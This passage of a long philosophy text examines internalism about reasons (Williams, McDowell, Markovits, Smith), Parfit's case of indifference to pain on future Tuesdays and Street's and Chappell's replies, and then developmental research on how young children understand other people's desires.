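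Matthieu Queloz, in *Internalism From the Ethnographic Stance* (2025), argues that this view of reasons underpins Williams's liberalism, and connects it with Williams's later interest in imaginatively taking up another person's outlook without endorsing it. That seems a good way to approach Owen, whose family never try to see the army as he sees it. It is less clear why we should approach the landlord in the same way.

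### Coming to see matters aright

In his 1995 reply to Williams, John McDowell agrees that anyone who comes to believe in an external reason must come to see the matter correctly, but denies that the person has to get there by deliberating correctly. People's outlooks can improve through upbringing, or through something more like a conversion than reasoning.

A man who hears string quartets as scraping might come to love them after a friend takes him to concerts for a year and hums the tunes to him on the way home. He may not have reasoned his way to loving them from anything he wanted before. Yet he will probably say that the music was worth hearing all along and that he had failed to notice. If we believe him, he had a reason to listen before he had any motive to, and that reason now explains why he buys tickets. In that case, Williams's argument fails at the step that equates considering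 a matter aright with deliberating correctly.

Williams could try to argue that his view covers this case, since he says that deliberation can include imagination, and perhaps the man could have come to appreciate the music by imagining it. But if he defines deliberation more broadly, he can rule out fewer claims about what people have reason to do. If a year of concerts is a sound deliberative route, a year at a military academy might be one too, and Owen's family could say that Owen has an internal reason to enlist after all.

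McDowell also faces a difficulty, because conversions can make people worse. Owen's family might wear him down until he sincerely believed in the honour of the Wingraves, and they would say that he finally saw matters aright. To disagree, we need a standard for telling improvement from corruption. McDowell doesn't think we can find one outside all ethical outlooks, so we have to rely on the sense of what matters that a good upbringing gives people. But Owen's family think they had a good upbringing. McDowell has shown how an external reason could explain an action, but we would need a further argument to show that Owen, or even the landlord, has one.

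### Must a reason be able to move us?

Markovits attacks the argument's starting point, the thought that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it, and would motivate them if they were rational. She calls this the "Motivating Intuition" and thinks it is attractive but false.

One of her examples comes from Michael Smith. A squash player has just suffered an embarrassing defeat and knows that he will hit his opponent if he stays on the court, so he has a good reason to leave immediately. If he were fully rational, he would control his temper and be motivated to stay and shake hands. So what he has reason to do isn't what he would be motivated to do if he were fully rational. Smith avoids this problem by asking what the player's fully rational self would advise his actual self to do.

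That change doesn't help with an example from Robert Johnson. A man is convinced that he is James Bond. The fact that he is deluded is an excellent reason for him to see a psychiatrist, and his rational self would advise him to go. But that fact can't be his reason for going, because if it could move him, he would no longer believe that he was James Bond.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle raises a similar problem without any delusion. Someone offers you a million dollars if, tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill, but if you form the intention you will get the money whether or not you drink. So you have a reason to form the intention, but if you are rational you can't form it for that reason, because you know that tomorrow you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. You might say that the money gives you a reason only to make yourself form the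 intention, perhaps by betting a friend that you will drink. Markovits replies that it would be strange to have a reason to bring about an intention that you had no reason to have.

Markovits's most realistic example is Captain Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in January 2009 after birds had disabled both engines. All 155 people on board survived. He said afterwards that he hadn't been thinking specifically about the passengers, because he was concentrating so hard on the landing. Their lives gave him a reason to land safely, but he probably did better by not thinking about that reason. Markovits uses the case to argue against the idea that we always ought to be moved by our reasons, and therefore must be able to be moved by them.

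The Sullenberger example is a weaker objection to Williams than the others. Sullenberger could have acted out of concern for his passengers, and this concern may help explain why he trained so carefully for emergencies. The man who thinks he is James Bond is a better counterexample. His delusion seems to be a reason for him to see a psychiatrist. A defender of Williams could correctly say that he might go because his friends are worried, which is a reason he can act on, but his delusion seems to be a better reason.

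Markovits gives up the Motivating Intuition but still rejects external reasons. On her version of internalism, a reason counts in favour of an action because it shows how the action relates to the agent's existing ends, for instance as a means to one of them or as a part of achieving it. The man who thinks he is James Bond presumably wants not to be deluded, so he has a reason to get help whether or not that reason can motivate him. She holds that our ends matter because they justify our actions, not because they motivate them.

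This doesn't help Owen's family either. None of his ends gives any value to becoming a soldier, so he still has no reason to enlist. Even if Williams's argument failed completely, his verdict about Owen could still be right.

Kate Manne also defends internalism without relying on Williams's argument. In *Not by Reasons Alone* (2011), she proposes that objective values provide our reasons but that our desires can veto them. She imagines an impoverished Vincent van Gogh writing to an advice columnist to ask whether he should give up painting and get a proper job. He says he doesn't care about comfort or success. An objectivist might still count his discomfort as a reason to stop. On Manne's view, comfort can provide a reason, but not for van Gogh if he truly doesn't care about it.

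For Manne, a desire is necessary for a reason but isn't its source. This would explain why a bare wish for a saucer of mud gives nobody a reason, since there is nothing of value to approve. Manne also allows the veto in moral cases, and accepts that some wicked people have no moral reason to reform. Like Williams, she can condemn the landlord but can't say that he has a reason to repair the boiler.

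### What would we all want if we were rational?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tried to satisfy both sides. He agreed with Williams that a person's reasons depend on what that person would want after ideal reflection. But he thought that everyone who reflected ideally would end up wanting the same things, at least where morality was concerned. If that is right, the landlord has a reason to repair the boiler even if he doesn't care, because he would want to repair it if he were fully rational.

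Smith asked which intrinsic desires, those we have for things for their own sake, would survive every rational criticism. We can criticise such a desire if the person would lose it after vividly imagining its object, or if it doesn't fit with the rest of what the person wants. But these tests still allow many differences. One woman might want above all to preserve wild places, and another to see as many people as possible living in comfort. Both could be well informed and perfectly coherent. If there were no further grounds for criticism, each would have reasons relative to her own desires, and so would the landlord.

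Smith therefore added that a desire must not be arbitrary. He explained this by convergence, holding that a thing is desirable, and can give us reasons, only if everyone whose desires survived rational criticism would want it. To allow for differences in taste, he supposed that the shared desires would include some version of a desire to satisfy whatever desires one happens to have. Ronnie and Bradley could then agree about what is desirable and still spend the evening differently.

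The convergence has to include every possible being whose desires survive criticism, not just all actual people. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, asks us to imagine that everyone wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would all agree, but only by accident, and if they had all wanted something else, morality would have been different.

If reflection wouldn't bring such beings to want the same things, then by Smith's definition nothing is desirable, and nobody has a normative reason to do anything. Some philosophers have concluded from his arguments that all our moral judgements are mistaken. To avoid that result, one can drop the requirement of convergence and say that each person's reasons come from what that person would want. That is close to Williams's position, and it again implies that the landlord has no reason to act differently. Sharon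 Street, for one, denies that coherent agents have to converge.

Smith based his optimism on how people argue about morality. They adjust their general principles to fit their judgements about particular cases, and vice versa. He expected that, as the arguments improved, careful people would come to agree about what is desirable and that their desires would follow their beliefs.

He now thinks that this argument fails, and he explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon comes to believe that we owe people duties that utilitarianism can't account for. Each has considered the other's premises and rejected them for reasons that satisfy him. If ideal reasoners converge, at least one of the two must have started from bad premises. But we can't identify the good premises as the ones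 that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because we would already need to know what is desirable, and convergence was supposed to tell us that.

In 1994 Smith suggested that people who resist convergence are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he never showed how to recognise these faults without first deciding who was right.

### What makes a good agent?

His new approach begins with what an agent is. Some kinds of thing, he says, come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite feeds off a host, so a parasite that does this more successfully is a better parasite. An agent has desires, forms beliefs about how to satisfy them, and acts accordingly, so we can rank agents by how well they do this without moral assumptions.

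Sharks are agents too, but Smith thinks they have no normative reasons, because they can't understand that they are open to criticism. Among creatures that can understand this, the ideal agent is the one who most reliably does what he has most reason to do. Doing so by luck isn't enough, because he must be someone who would still do it if his circumstances were different.

Smith first considers an ideal agent who is well informed, coherent and self-controlled, but whose basic desires can be anything. This agent's success is fragile. At twenty he may want to spend his life at sea, and so give away money that he will want for medical school at forty. By doing what he has most reason to do now, he stops his later self from doing what he will have most reason to do then. Other people can also stop him, unless their desires happen to fit with his or he can dominate them or keep out of their way.

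Smith's remedy is to say that an ideal agent must have two particular desires, and that anyone who lacks them is open to rational criticism:

One desire is that everyone be helped, meaning that all agents should be able to satisfy their desires and to find out how. Another is a desire not to interfere with anyone's use of these abilities, as long as that person isn't interfering with others.

He also supposes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, so each can rely on the others not to interfere. If one of them finds that he doesn't care whether he interferes with others, he can recognise this as a fault and use his self-control to make himself do what he has reason to do.

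The weakest part of this argument is the step from concern for oneself to concern for everyone. It is easy to see why a good agent would avoid sabotaging his own future. But what protects him from his neighbours' interference is their wish to help him, not his wish to help them. Smith avoids this problem by counting an agent as ideal partly because his neighbours are ideal. It is odd to judge an agent by the company he happens to have, just as it would be odd to call a parasite a better parasite because its host is placid.

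David Enoch has raised a more general objection to theories of this kind by asking why anyone should care about being a good agent. The landlord might agree that he falls short of the ideal and ask what that has to do with the boiler. Smith can reply that the landlord can't give up being an agent, since he is one whenever he acts on his desires, but the landlord can still give up trying to be a good one. Smith says he has shown only that his conception of the ideal agent is better than the one he started from, not that it is the best available.

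### What we are still free to want

If the argument works, it restores convergence on a smaller scale. All possible ideal agents want everyone to have help and want not to interfere. Everyone therefore has reasons to help and not to interfere, whatever they want, and Smith identifies these with moral reasons. All our other reasons depend on desires that an ideal agent could have or lack. He now says that he was wrong in 1994 to demand that these reasons be non-arbitrary too, because their arbitrariness leaves us free to choose how to live.

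His example in a 2018 lecture, *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, is the desire for a particular flavour of ice cream. You can have this desire or lack it, feel it strongly or weakly, or give it up next year, without being irrational.

Required and optional desires can conflict. In *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, Smith imagines that he is on his way to catch a train to a play he has always wanted to see when he comes across someone struggling with parcels. If he stops to help, he will miss the play. The stranger's difficulty gives him a reason to help that he would have even if he didn't care, but his reason to see the play depends on his wanting to see it. If the second reason is at least as weighty as the first, as it may be, he does nothing wrong by catching his train. The 2024 paper is very vague about how much weight each reason has, and Smith thinks societies will partly have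 to settle this by agreeing on rules.

Owen's family want him to become a soldier, but they can get what they want only by interfering with what he wants, so on this view the requirement not to interfere doesn't oblige him to give way. If an enemy were about to invade, the requirement to help might give him a reason to enlist, but anyone else able to fight would have that reason too, whether or not their ancestors were soldiers.

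The view also allows for people whose desires are much odder than Owen's. The woman who wants to eat light bulbs could be an ideal agent if she would still want to eat them when fully informed, and if that desire fitted with everything else she wanted. She would then have some reason to eat them, as long as they didn't belong to other people.

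## Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays: can a coherent desire be mistaken?

Derek Parfit also imagined a man whose aim is familiar, unlike the wish to eat light bulbs. The man wants to avoid pain, except pain on future Tuesdays, and this exception can leave him much worse off.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he is indifferent to pleasures and pains on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday. Parfit rules out several ways of explaining this preference. The man knows that Tuesday's pain would be much worse and that he is the one who would feel it. He isn't superstitious about Tuesdays, and he knows that the calendar is only a convention. Although he doesn't care beforehand about what will happen to him on a Tuesday, he minds it as much as anyone would when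 the day arrives.

We can write down how he makes plans. Suppose he scores pains from 0 to 10 and has to choose, on a Sunday, when to have an operation. He picks the plan with the lowest total:

The total is the sum of w(d) × pain(d) over all future days d, where w(d) is 0 if d is a Tuesday and 1 otherwise.

On Sunday, the man scores each operation by multiplying how much he cares about pain on that day by how bad the pain would be, and he chooses the lower score. An operation on Tuesday without anaesthetic scores 0 × 10 = 0. An operation on Wednesday with anaesthetic, which leaves him with a sore arm, scores 1 × 1 = 1, so he chooses Tuesday. His preferences that Sunday are consistent. Because he ranks every plan on a single scale, he can't prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is Parfit's example of an irrational set of desires.

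He even passes Anscombe's test. If we ask why he wants the operation on Tuesday, he can say it will spare him pain on Wednesday, and anyone can see the good in that. He runs out of answers only when we ask why Tuesday's pain doesn't count. His indifference explains his choice and would let us predict many others, but the dispute is about whether he is making a mistake.

### Preferring the worse of two pains

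Parfit thinks he is, for reasons we can set out like this:

1. A pain is no less painful, and no less the man's own, because it falls on a Tuesday.
2. Nothing else about Tuesdays gives him a reason to prefer having pain then.
3. So he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.
4. Anyone who does that is open to rational criticism.

Parfit uses "irrational" to mean only "open to rational criticism", and he says that irrationality comes in degrees. In an interview, Parfit (1995) compares the man's attitude with the common tendency to put off an ordeal even when we know that waiting will make it worse. He says that the delay won't make the ordeal, when it comes, "any less painful, or any less ours", and concludes that the delay itself is no reason to postpone it. If he is right, most of us are open to a milder form of the same criticism.

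A subjectivist can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth by saying that people don't need reasons for their most basic preferences, such as preferring chocolate to vanilla. Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, replies that we have reasons for wanting things as well as for doing things, and that these reasons come from what is good or worth achieving. He thinks this is the deepest disagreement between the two sides, deeper than any about action.

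Subjectivists have tried to criticise odd desires without accepting reasons of this kind. They can say that a desire gives someone a reason only if it would survive ideal deliberation, in which the person knows the relevant facts, thinks clearly and is free from distorting influences. Parfit calls this the Deliberative Theory. Its defenders could define "thinking clearly" so that nobody who thinks clearly has the desires we find irrational, but they would first have to decide which desires are irrational, and so concede his point. Or they could predict that clear thinkers will not have such desires. Parfit says that this is hard to know, and that a complete theory of rationality should imply whether a desire is irrational even if no clear thinker would have it.

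Writers on artificial intelligence have also discussed the Tuesday case from *Reasons and Persons*. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay that questions whether high intelligence is compatible with every possible goal, suggests that a fully rational hedonist would lose his indifference because he would recognise that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad his pains are. But Parfit's man already knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much. If he has failed to recognise anything, it is that he has a reason to care about that pain now, and a subjectivist denies that he has any such reason.

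An irrational desire can still give someone a reason indirectly, just as the man who turns on radios would have a reason to do so if silent ones distracted him. If Parfit's man would spend two days dreading an operation on Wednesday but would wait cheerfully for one on Tuesday, avoiding that dread is a reason to choose Tuesday. But the dread would have to be severe to outweigh the pain of an operation without anaesthetic.

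In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit turned this kind of case into a general attack on subjectivism. Kirchin (2017) summarises one of his arguments in *Reading Parfit*. Suppose a subjectivist says that we have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil our informed desires. If "have most reason to do" just means "would best fulfil our informed desires", she has said only that what best fulfils our desires best fulfils our desires. If she is instead making a real claim about what counts in favour of acting, it implies that anyone with an informed desire to go through great pain has most reason to choose the pain, which Parfit finds incredible.

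### The man who changes at midnight, and the man who doesn't

Sharon Street accepts most of what Parfit finds incredible. In a passage that Julia Driver quotes in her chapter of *Reading Parfit*, Street says that if we had come alive with entirely different evaluative attitudes, our reasons would have been entirely different too. But she thinks the attitude that matters is valuing, which involves more than wanting something or having a bare urge.

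In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), Street argues that Parfit's example seems so damaging because we haven't imagined it in enough detail. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that she distinguishes two ways of filling in the details.

On one reading, which is closer to Parfit's wording, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is glad that he has booked the painful operation for Tuesday, but as soon as Tuesday begins, he is horrified. Suppose he would pay the hospital £10 on Monday to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and another £10 just after midnight to move it back. He would have spent £20 and the operation would still be on Wednesday. If he saw this coming, he might pay the hospital on Monday to ignore his calls on Tuesday. Street describes the man's earlier and later stages as being at war,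 with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday stage suffer and the Tuesday stage trying to undo the plot.

Something is clearly wrong with this man, but a subjectivist can say that he keeps undoing his own plans, without saying that Tuesday's pain gives him a reason on Monday. Chappell adds that it is almost as if a new agent took over the man's body every Tuesday, so we may also object to how the man treats that agent on other days. When we call him irrational, we may partly be reacting to the waste in his undone plans, or to something like cruelty.

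In the other version of the case, the man doesn't care about Tuesday's pain before, during or after it. Street imagines a creature, Indy, whose strange evolutionary history has given him a regular psychological cycle. During one part of the cycle, which happens to fall on Tuesdays, Indy feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning coals. He notices the pain, but it doesn't upset him. If he were locked in a dungeon with no clock, he could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain.

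Indy seems odd but sensible. If he has to have an operation, he should clearly have it on a day when it won't distress him. Street concludes that the charge of irrationality becomes much less convincing once we picture a coherent version of the man in detail, and that if he really is coherent, he isn't making a mistake.

She is right that the details matter. But Indy isn't Parfit's man, who minds pain on Tuesdays as much as on other days. The man who changes at midnight is much closer to him, and his preferences conflict only between different times. On Monday they are as orderly as the formula for his plans. A subjectivist who looks only at what he cares about on Monday has to say that he is right to book the operation. She can call his life as a whole incoherent, but then she must explain why he should care about that on Monday.

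### Caligula

Street calls characters like Indy ideally coherent eccentrics. The most disturbing of them is the ideally coherent Caligula, whom she takes from Allan Gibbard. Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He understands what suffering is like, and nothing else he values conflicts with his cruelty. He has no regrets and never will, whereas Parfit's man would agree on Tuesday that he had chosen badly.

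Street concedes that Caligula has most reason to torture people and that he makes no mistake in doing so. She tries to make this easier to accept by pointing out that real people are almost never as coherent as he is, so her view doesn't imply that any actual torturer is like him. She thinks that if we managed to imagine him fully, he would seem so alien that we would be less confident that he was missing something. She also suggests distinguishing moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. We can then say that what he does is morally wrong, and we have excellent reasons of our own to stop him.

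Many readers will still feel that she has given up too much. Driver's chapter tries to explain a similar feeling. Driver discusses a story in which a man called Craig kills Jack and Jill because they are blocking traffic while they argue, and the storyteller adds that he did the right thing. We can accept talking mice in a story, but we resist the claim that Craig was right. One explanation is that moral truths are necessary, so we can't imagine that he was right, just as we can't imagine that two and two make five. Driver thinks that we are instead unwilling to go against our deepest moral commitments. If so, our reaction to Caligula may show how much we care about his victims without showing that he has a reason to care about them.

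Driver agrees with Street that our reasons depend on what we are like, but thinks that some of them depend on what social beings share, such as a capacity for sympathy, and not on one person's idiosyncrasies. Anyone who corrected for their own position and took a more general view, as Hume recommended, would approve of concern for others. On her account, moral reasons are contingent, because creatures without sympathy might not have them, but an individual can't escape them just by having unusual desires.

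This works for the landlord who lets his tenants freeze, as long as he is a normal social being. Its implications for Caligula are less clear. Driver has to explain why sympathy should give him reasons if he has none, or why he should act on it rather than on his cruelty if he has some but it never moves him. She acknowledges that her argument risks circularity by building moral concern into the starting point from which she derives it, but she believes that a purely naturalistic description of the starting point can avoid this. In any case, her account covers only moral reasons, and a man who ignores his own pain on Tuesdays can be as sympathetic to other people as anyone else.

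### Going by the calendar

Chappell thinks both of Street's versions leave out the person Parfit's example is about. Indy's pain on Tuesdays isn't as bad as his pain on other days, so he may just be an ordinary man who prefers to have pain when it won't make him suffer. To test indifference to Tuesdays as such, we need someone whose experiences are the same every day and who discounts a pain because he thinks of it as a Tuesday's pain. If he wrongly believes it is Wednesday, pain will be as agonising for him as on a real Wednesday.

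Chappell proposes offering a choice between two sessions in an experience machine, a device that can produce any experience:

- On Tuesday, the machine will make him suffer intensely. It will also make him believe that it is Wednesday, or use some other means to prevent him from detaching himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine will make him suffer moderately.

The man who goes by the calendar chooses Tuesday because the pain will in fact fall on a Tuesday. Chappell then asks what Indy would choose. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, only good at not suffering then. If he chooses Tuesday, he is choosing much worse suffering because of its date and no longer looks sensible.

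This is a good reply to Street's use of Indy, since it shows that Indy seemed reasonable only because he didn't suffer, but it doesn't show that the man who goes by the calendar has made an error. Chappell says that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays still seems as irrational as ever, and many people will agree. But Street can say that the man is coherent and makes no mistake, as she said of Caligula. To disagree, we have to say that the suffering gives him a reason to avoid it whatever he cares about, which she rejects.

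The machine does raise a new problem for subjectivists who count only informed desires. The man inside it begs for the pain to stop because he thinks it is Wednesday. If he knew it was Tuesday, he wouldn't mind. His wish for the pain to stop therefore depends on a false belief, like the wish to drink petrol that looks like gin, and it seems to follow that he has no reason to want the pain to stop. That is very hard to believe of someone in agony. A subjectivist could avoid this conclusion by counting the man's dislike of the pain whether or not he would still dislike it if he knew the date. The man would then have a reason to end the session once it had begun, but this leaves open whether he had any reason, the day before, not to choose it.

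### Does Tuesday's reason count on Monday?

Subjectivists disagree about whether only present desires ultimately give us reasons. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, introduces the problem with a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock along the edge of a cliff. He knows that if he falls he may be in terrible pain and spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, cursing his younger self, but he doesn't care about that now. Shemmer lists Williams, Schroeder and Street among the subjectivists who think that only present desires count. On their view, the hiker has no reason to be careful unless being careful would serve a desire he has now. Parfit treats this implication as a decisive objection to subjectivism.

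David Sobel tries to meet the objection with the principle that if a person will have a reason to get something later, the person has a reason now to help bring it about. Sobel thinks that part of being in agony is wanting it to stop. So on Tuesday the man who changes at midnight will have a reason to avoid the agony, and by Sobel's principle he has a reason on Monday not to book it.

If this works, a subjectivist can say that the man is making a mistake. The reason he ignores comes from a desire, though one he will have only on Tuesday. But the principle applies to him on Monday whether or not he cares about his later desires. Sobel sees nothing suspicious in that, because subjectivists have always accepted that we have reason to take the means to our ends, and that principle doesn't depend on our caring about it either.

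Shemmer replies that Sobel needs to justify the new principle and can't do so without assuming it. Sobel says that anyone who follows it will serve his own concerns. That is true if the man's concerns on Monday include those he will have on Tuesday, but this is what is in dispute. Pointing out that he is the same person on both days doesn't help either. Shemmer says that my birthday ten years from now will be my birthday, but that doesn't mean I should celebrate it today.

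The appeal to identity would also give us too many reasons. Imagine that two years ago I wanted to dig a ditch to protect my house from floods. I never dug it, and a hurricane has since destroyed the house. The desire was mine, but I have no reason to dig now. Sobel could restrict the principle to reasons we will have in the future, but Shemmer thinks it would still give us too many. Suppose I will one day lose all my intellectual interests and live only to make money. I don't think such a life would be wrong, but it doesn't attract me now. It would be strange if I had to start working today for that future self's success.

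Most people would probably say that Tuesday's agony matters on Monday, but they would be much less sure about the money. A subjectivist who wants future reasons to avoid agony, but not future reasons to get rich, to count as reasons now must explain what is special about agony. The obvious answer, which Parfit would accept, is that agony is bad to undergo.

Shemmer doesn't treat agony as special. He thinks future reasons sometimes count now and sometimes don't, and that this can vary between people. His explanation is that people are often wrong about what they care about. The hiker may think he cares only about feeling free, when he also cares about the years ahead. Since people know they make such mistakes, what they really care about now can give them reasons to adopt stable policies about the future instead of relying on how they feel at the moment. Following a rule such as "always use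 the rope" may serve the hiker's real concerns better than following his mood on the cliff.

This account gives a subjectivist a sensible response to hikers, smokers and students who don't work. It doesn't apply to Parfit's man, because Parfit stipulates that he really doesn't care about future Tuesdays. He hasn't misread himself, so a policy of protecting his Tuesdays wouldn't serve any hidden concern. If he happened to value a settled life, he might have a reason to stop fighting with himself every week, but that reason would come from the value he places on a settled life. Without that value, Shemmer can't say that he is mistaken. His choice would be an error only if he had a desire-independent reason, or if a principle like Sobel's applied to him whatever he now cares about.

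### Which idealised self?

Parfit stipulates that his man knows the facts and has desires that fit together, so there is a definite answer to what the man would want after ideal deliberation. But ordinary people have conflicting attitudes, and idealising them in this way may lead to more than one result.

A woman might keep postponing an operation that will hurt more the longer she waits. She hates the thought of pain tomorrow, thinks she ought to care equally about all her days, and admires people who live in the present. We might ask her to vividly picture having the operation tomorrow and having it later. If she pictures tomorrow's operation first, she may be too frightened to give the later one proper attention. If she starts with the later one, she may ring the hospital at once. Or she could consider the whole matter calmly and decide that her fear of tomorrow's pain deserves no special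 weight. None of these methods has to involve a false belief.

Someone who believes in desire-independent reasons can ask which method best helps the woman see the reasons she has, though it may be hard to find out. Subjectivists can't choose a method this way, because they think the outcome of the right method determines what she has reason to do, so there are no independent reasons for the method to identify. They could choose a method without consulting her attitudes, but they would then have to explain why its results have authority over her. They could let her actual attitudes decide, but these include the conflict she wanted to resolve. Or they could ask which method she would choose if idealised, but they would then need to say how to idealise her for that purpose.

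Adding more information doesn't obviously help. Suppose that ten years of meditation would leave the woman as calm about pain as the monk on the coals. She might then say that she now understood pain, while her sister said that the meditation had numbed her, even if they agreed about every fact of her biology and history. A subjectivist may have to accept that for some people several idealised selves are equally good guides, and that part of deciding what matters to them is choosing which to follow. That seems tolerable when someone is choosing a career, but less so when the choice decides whether a person has any reason to avoid agony.

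### The cost of each answer

If Parfit is right, the man has a reason on Monday to avoid Tuesday's agony, even though neither learning more facts nor reasoning from what he cares about on Monday would lead him to recognize it. Parfit must accept that such reasons exist and that we can't explain them in terms of anything else, and he does. He says that the concept of a reason is as basic as those of time and reality, and that "counts in favour of" is only another way of saying "is a reason for". Anyone who finds this mysterious will ask how we detect such reasons, and why a man who thinks clearly about his pain should fail to notice one.

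If Street is right, someone can choose the worse of two agonies, knowing fully what it will be like, and not be mistaken. She can't soften this conclusion by pointing out that Indy doesn't mind his pain, because the man who chooses by the calendar will mind his. She also can't say that Caligula is missing anything. It is reassuring that such people are rare, but her theory would apply to them equally if they were common.

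Subjectivists can still accept that other people have reasons to help Parfit's man. If his wife cares about how he will feel on Tuesday, she has a good reason to ring the hospital on Monday and change the appointment. But on the subjectivist view, he has no reason to thank her until Tuesday begins.

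## A puppet with a spiteful wish: how young children explain what others want

The wife of Parfit's man can predict that he will book his operation for a Tuesday, even if she thinks the idea is terrible. She only has to remember that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Adults take account of desires they don't share all the time, and developmental psychologists have tried to find out when children begin to. Some think children at first explain an action by what is good about its result, and only later by how things look to the agent. Others think children understand other people's desires from very early on, including desires the children themselves find absurd or nasty.

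### Explaining actions without desires

Josef Perner, a psychologist, and Johannes Roessler, a philosopher, believe that children start with what is good. Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018), in *The practical other*, give the example of someone going to a cafeteria. A simple explanation of why you are going there is that

It would be good for you to have something to eat, and going to the cafeteria is a good way to get it.

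Davidson would mention a pro attitude towards eating and a belief about the cafeteria. This explanation includes only facts, which together count in favour of going. A child who explains your trip this way cites a normative reason and assumes that you will act on it. Perner and Roessler call such explanations teleological, from the Greek word for a goal, and they call someone who can explain actions only this way a pure teleologist.

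A pure teleologist can still know something about people's minds. She may know that hunger is unpleasant and that this is part of what makes eating good for you. She can also take your abilities into account. If you have just had a knee operation, she won't expect you to walk to the cafeteria, and she may see your hunger as a reason to fetch you food. But if you set off for a cafeteria that closed an hour ago, she can't explain your action, because nothing counts in favour of going.

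According to Perner and Roessler, children learn to handle such cases at about the age of four, using what they call teleology-in-perspective. Children still look for something that would favour the action, but in the situation as the agent sees it. You think the cafeteria is open, and if it were, you would have a good reason to go there. Perner and colleagues hold that a false belief can explain an action only because, if true, it would help give the agent a good reason. They say something similar about mistaken goals, such as eating three full meals a day against your doctor's orders.

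Their view resembles Anscombe's demand that we see some good in what a person wants, although an older child need only see how it looks good to that person. They contrast it with the theory that children learn a law about what desires and beliefs cause people to do, such as that people always do what they believe will get them what they want. With such a law, we could predict people's actions without asking whether the actions made sense, and Quinn's radio man would be as easy to understand as a man looking for lunch. Perner and colleagues also reject the idea that a child has to imagine being the other person. In 2010 Perner and Roessler wrote that we all start life believing in external reasons, which Williams thought didn't exist.

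Other psychologists, including Henry Wellman, think that children understand desires before beliefs. Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022), in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*, give two reasons for expecting this. First, children may get more practice with desires, because we usually explain actions without mentioning beliefs. We say that a woman opened a window because she wanted some air, and don't add that she thought opening it would let air in. Second, a belief ought to be true, so a child who ascribes a false one has to resist the assumption that other people see things as they are. Desires don't have to match the way things are, so ascribing an unfulfilled desire should be easier.

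Psychologists call this the asymmetry account. They call Perner and Roessler's view the symmetry account because it implies that children learn at the same age to take other people's perspectives on what is good and on what is true.

### Where will Max look?

Heinz Wimmer and Perner published the standard test of whether children understand false beliefs in 1983. A boy called Max puts his chocolate in one place and goes away. While he is gone, someone moves it. The experimenter asks a child where Max will look when he comes back. Children under about four usually say he will look where the chocolate is now, although he has no way of knowing it is there. Older children say he will look where he left it.

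The younger children make the same mistake as a pure teleologist, who would reason that it would be good for Max to have his chocolate and that the way to get it is to go where it is. But the asymmetry account fits their mistake too, since they might understand that Max wants chocolate and be wrong only about what he believes. To decide between the accounts, we need to know whether a child who fails this test can still understand a desire for something that isn't good.

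Perner and Roessler also propose that older children get the answer right by keeping a record of what Max has seen and working out what he would have good reason to do if that record were still accurate. If so, children should get a false-belief question wrong whenever they would get the matching "what if" question wrong.

Researchers tested this with a story about a mother who puts sweets on a high shelf, which her tall son can reach but her small daughter can't. The son takes the sweets to his room. When asked where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead, most seven- and eight-year-olds said in her room, although she couldn't have reached them. Brian Leahy, Eva Rafetseder and Perner changed the story so that the boy stoops on his way back to his room and his mother mistakes him for her daughter. According to *The practical other*, children who heard this version made the same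 mistake when asked where the mother thinks the sweets are. The question should have been easy if they had simply imagined being the mother, because she knows that her daughter can't reach the shelf.

This supports Perner and Roessler's theory about beliefs. But the evidence comes from a conference poster, and children might find both questions hard just because the story is complicated. The evidence also doesn't show how children understand desires.

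### Broccoli and crackers

In 1997 Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik published an experiment that seems to show children understand desires long before they are four. An adult tasted broccoli and crackers in front of a toddler, acted delighted with one food and disgusted by the other, and then asked for more. Most of the toddlers preferred crackers. At 14 months they tended to give the adult crackers even if she had liked the broccoli, but at 18 months they gave her the broccoli.

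The older toddlers seem to have understood that she wanted something they didn't want themselves. Schünemann and colleagues' own results count against Perner and Roessler, but both groups agree that the experiment doesn't show this understanding. A toddler may think that broccoli is good for her and crackers are good for me, just as rotten meat is good for hyenas but not for people. The toddler would then be relying on a fact about each eater and wouldn't have to consider the adult's point of view. Ines's brother could likewise explain her coffee by saying that it is good for people to have what they enjoy.

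People's desires are harder to explain in this way when they conflict. Suppose two people are in a boat at a fork in a river, and one wants to go left while the other wants to go right. Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues used conflicts like this and found that three-year-olds who mostly failed false-belief tests could say what each person wanted and how each would feel about the result. Priewasser, Roessler and Perner (2013) objected in *Competition as rational action* that a child can answer these questions by thinking about one passenger at a time. They wanted a situation in which one person's goal makes sense only in light of the other's.

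### Stealing beads

They therefore had 71 children aged three to five play a game in groups of three. Each child had an upright stand, and the first to fill theirs with beads won. The children took turns throwing a die and could take beads from a shared basket or from another player's stand.

A child got the same number of beads wherever she took them from, so the only reason to poach, or take beads from another player, was to stop that player from winning. Perner and Roessler think that a pure teleologist can't understand this reason. To her, a goal has to be really desirable, and it can't be desirable both for a stand to fill up and for it to stay empty.

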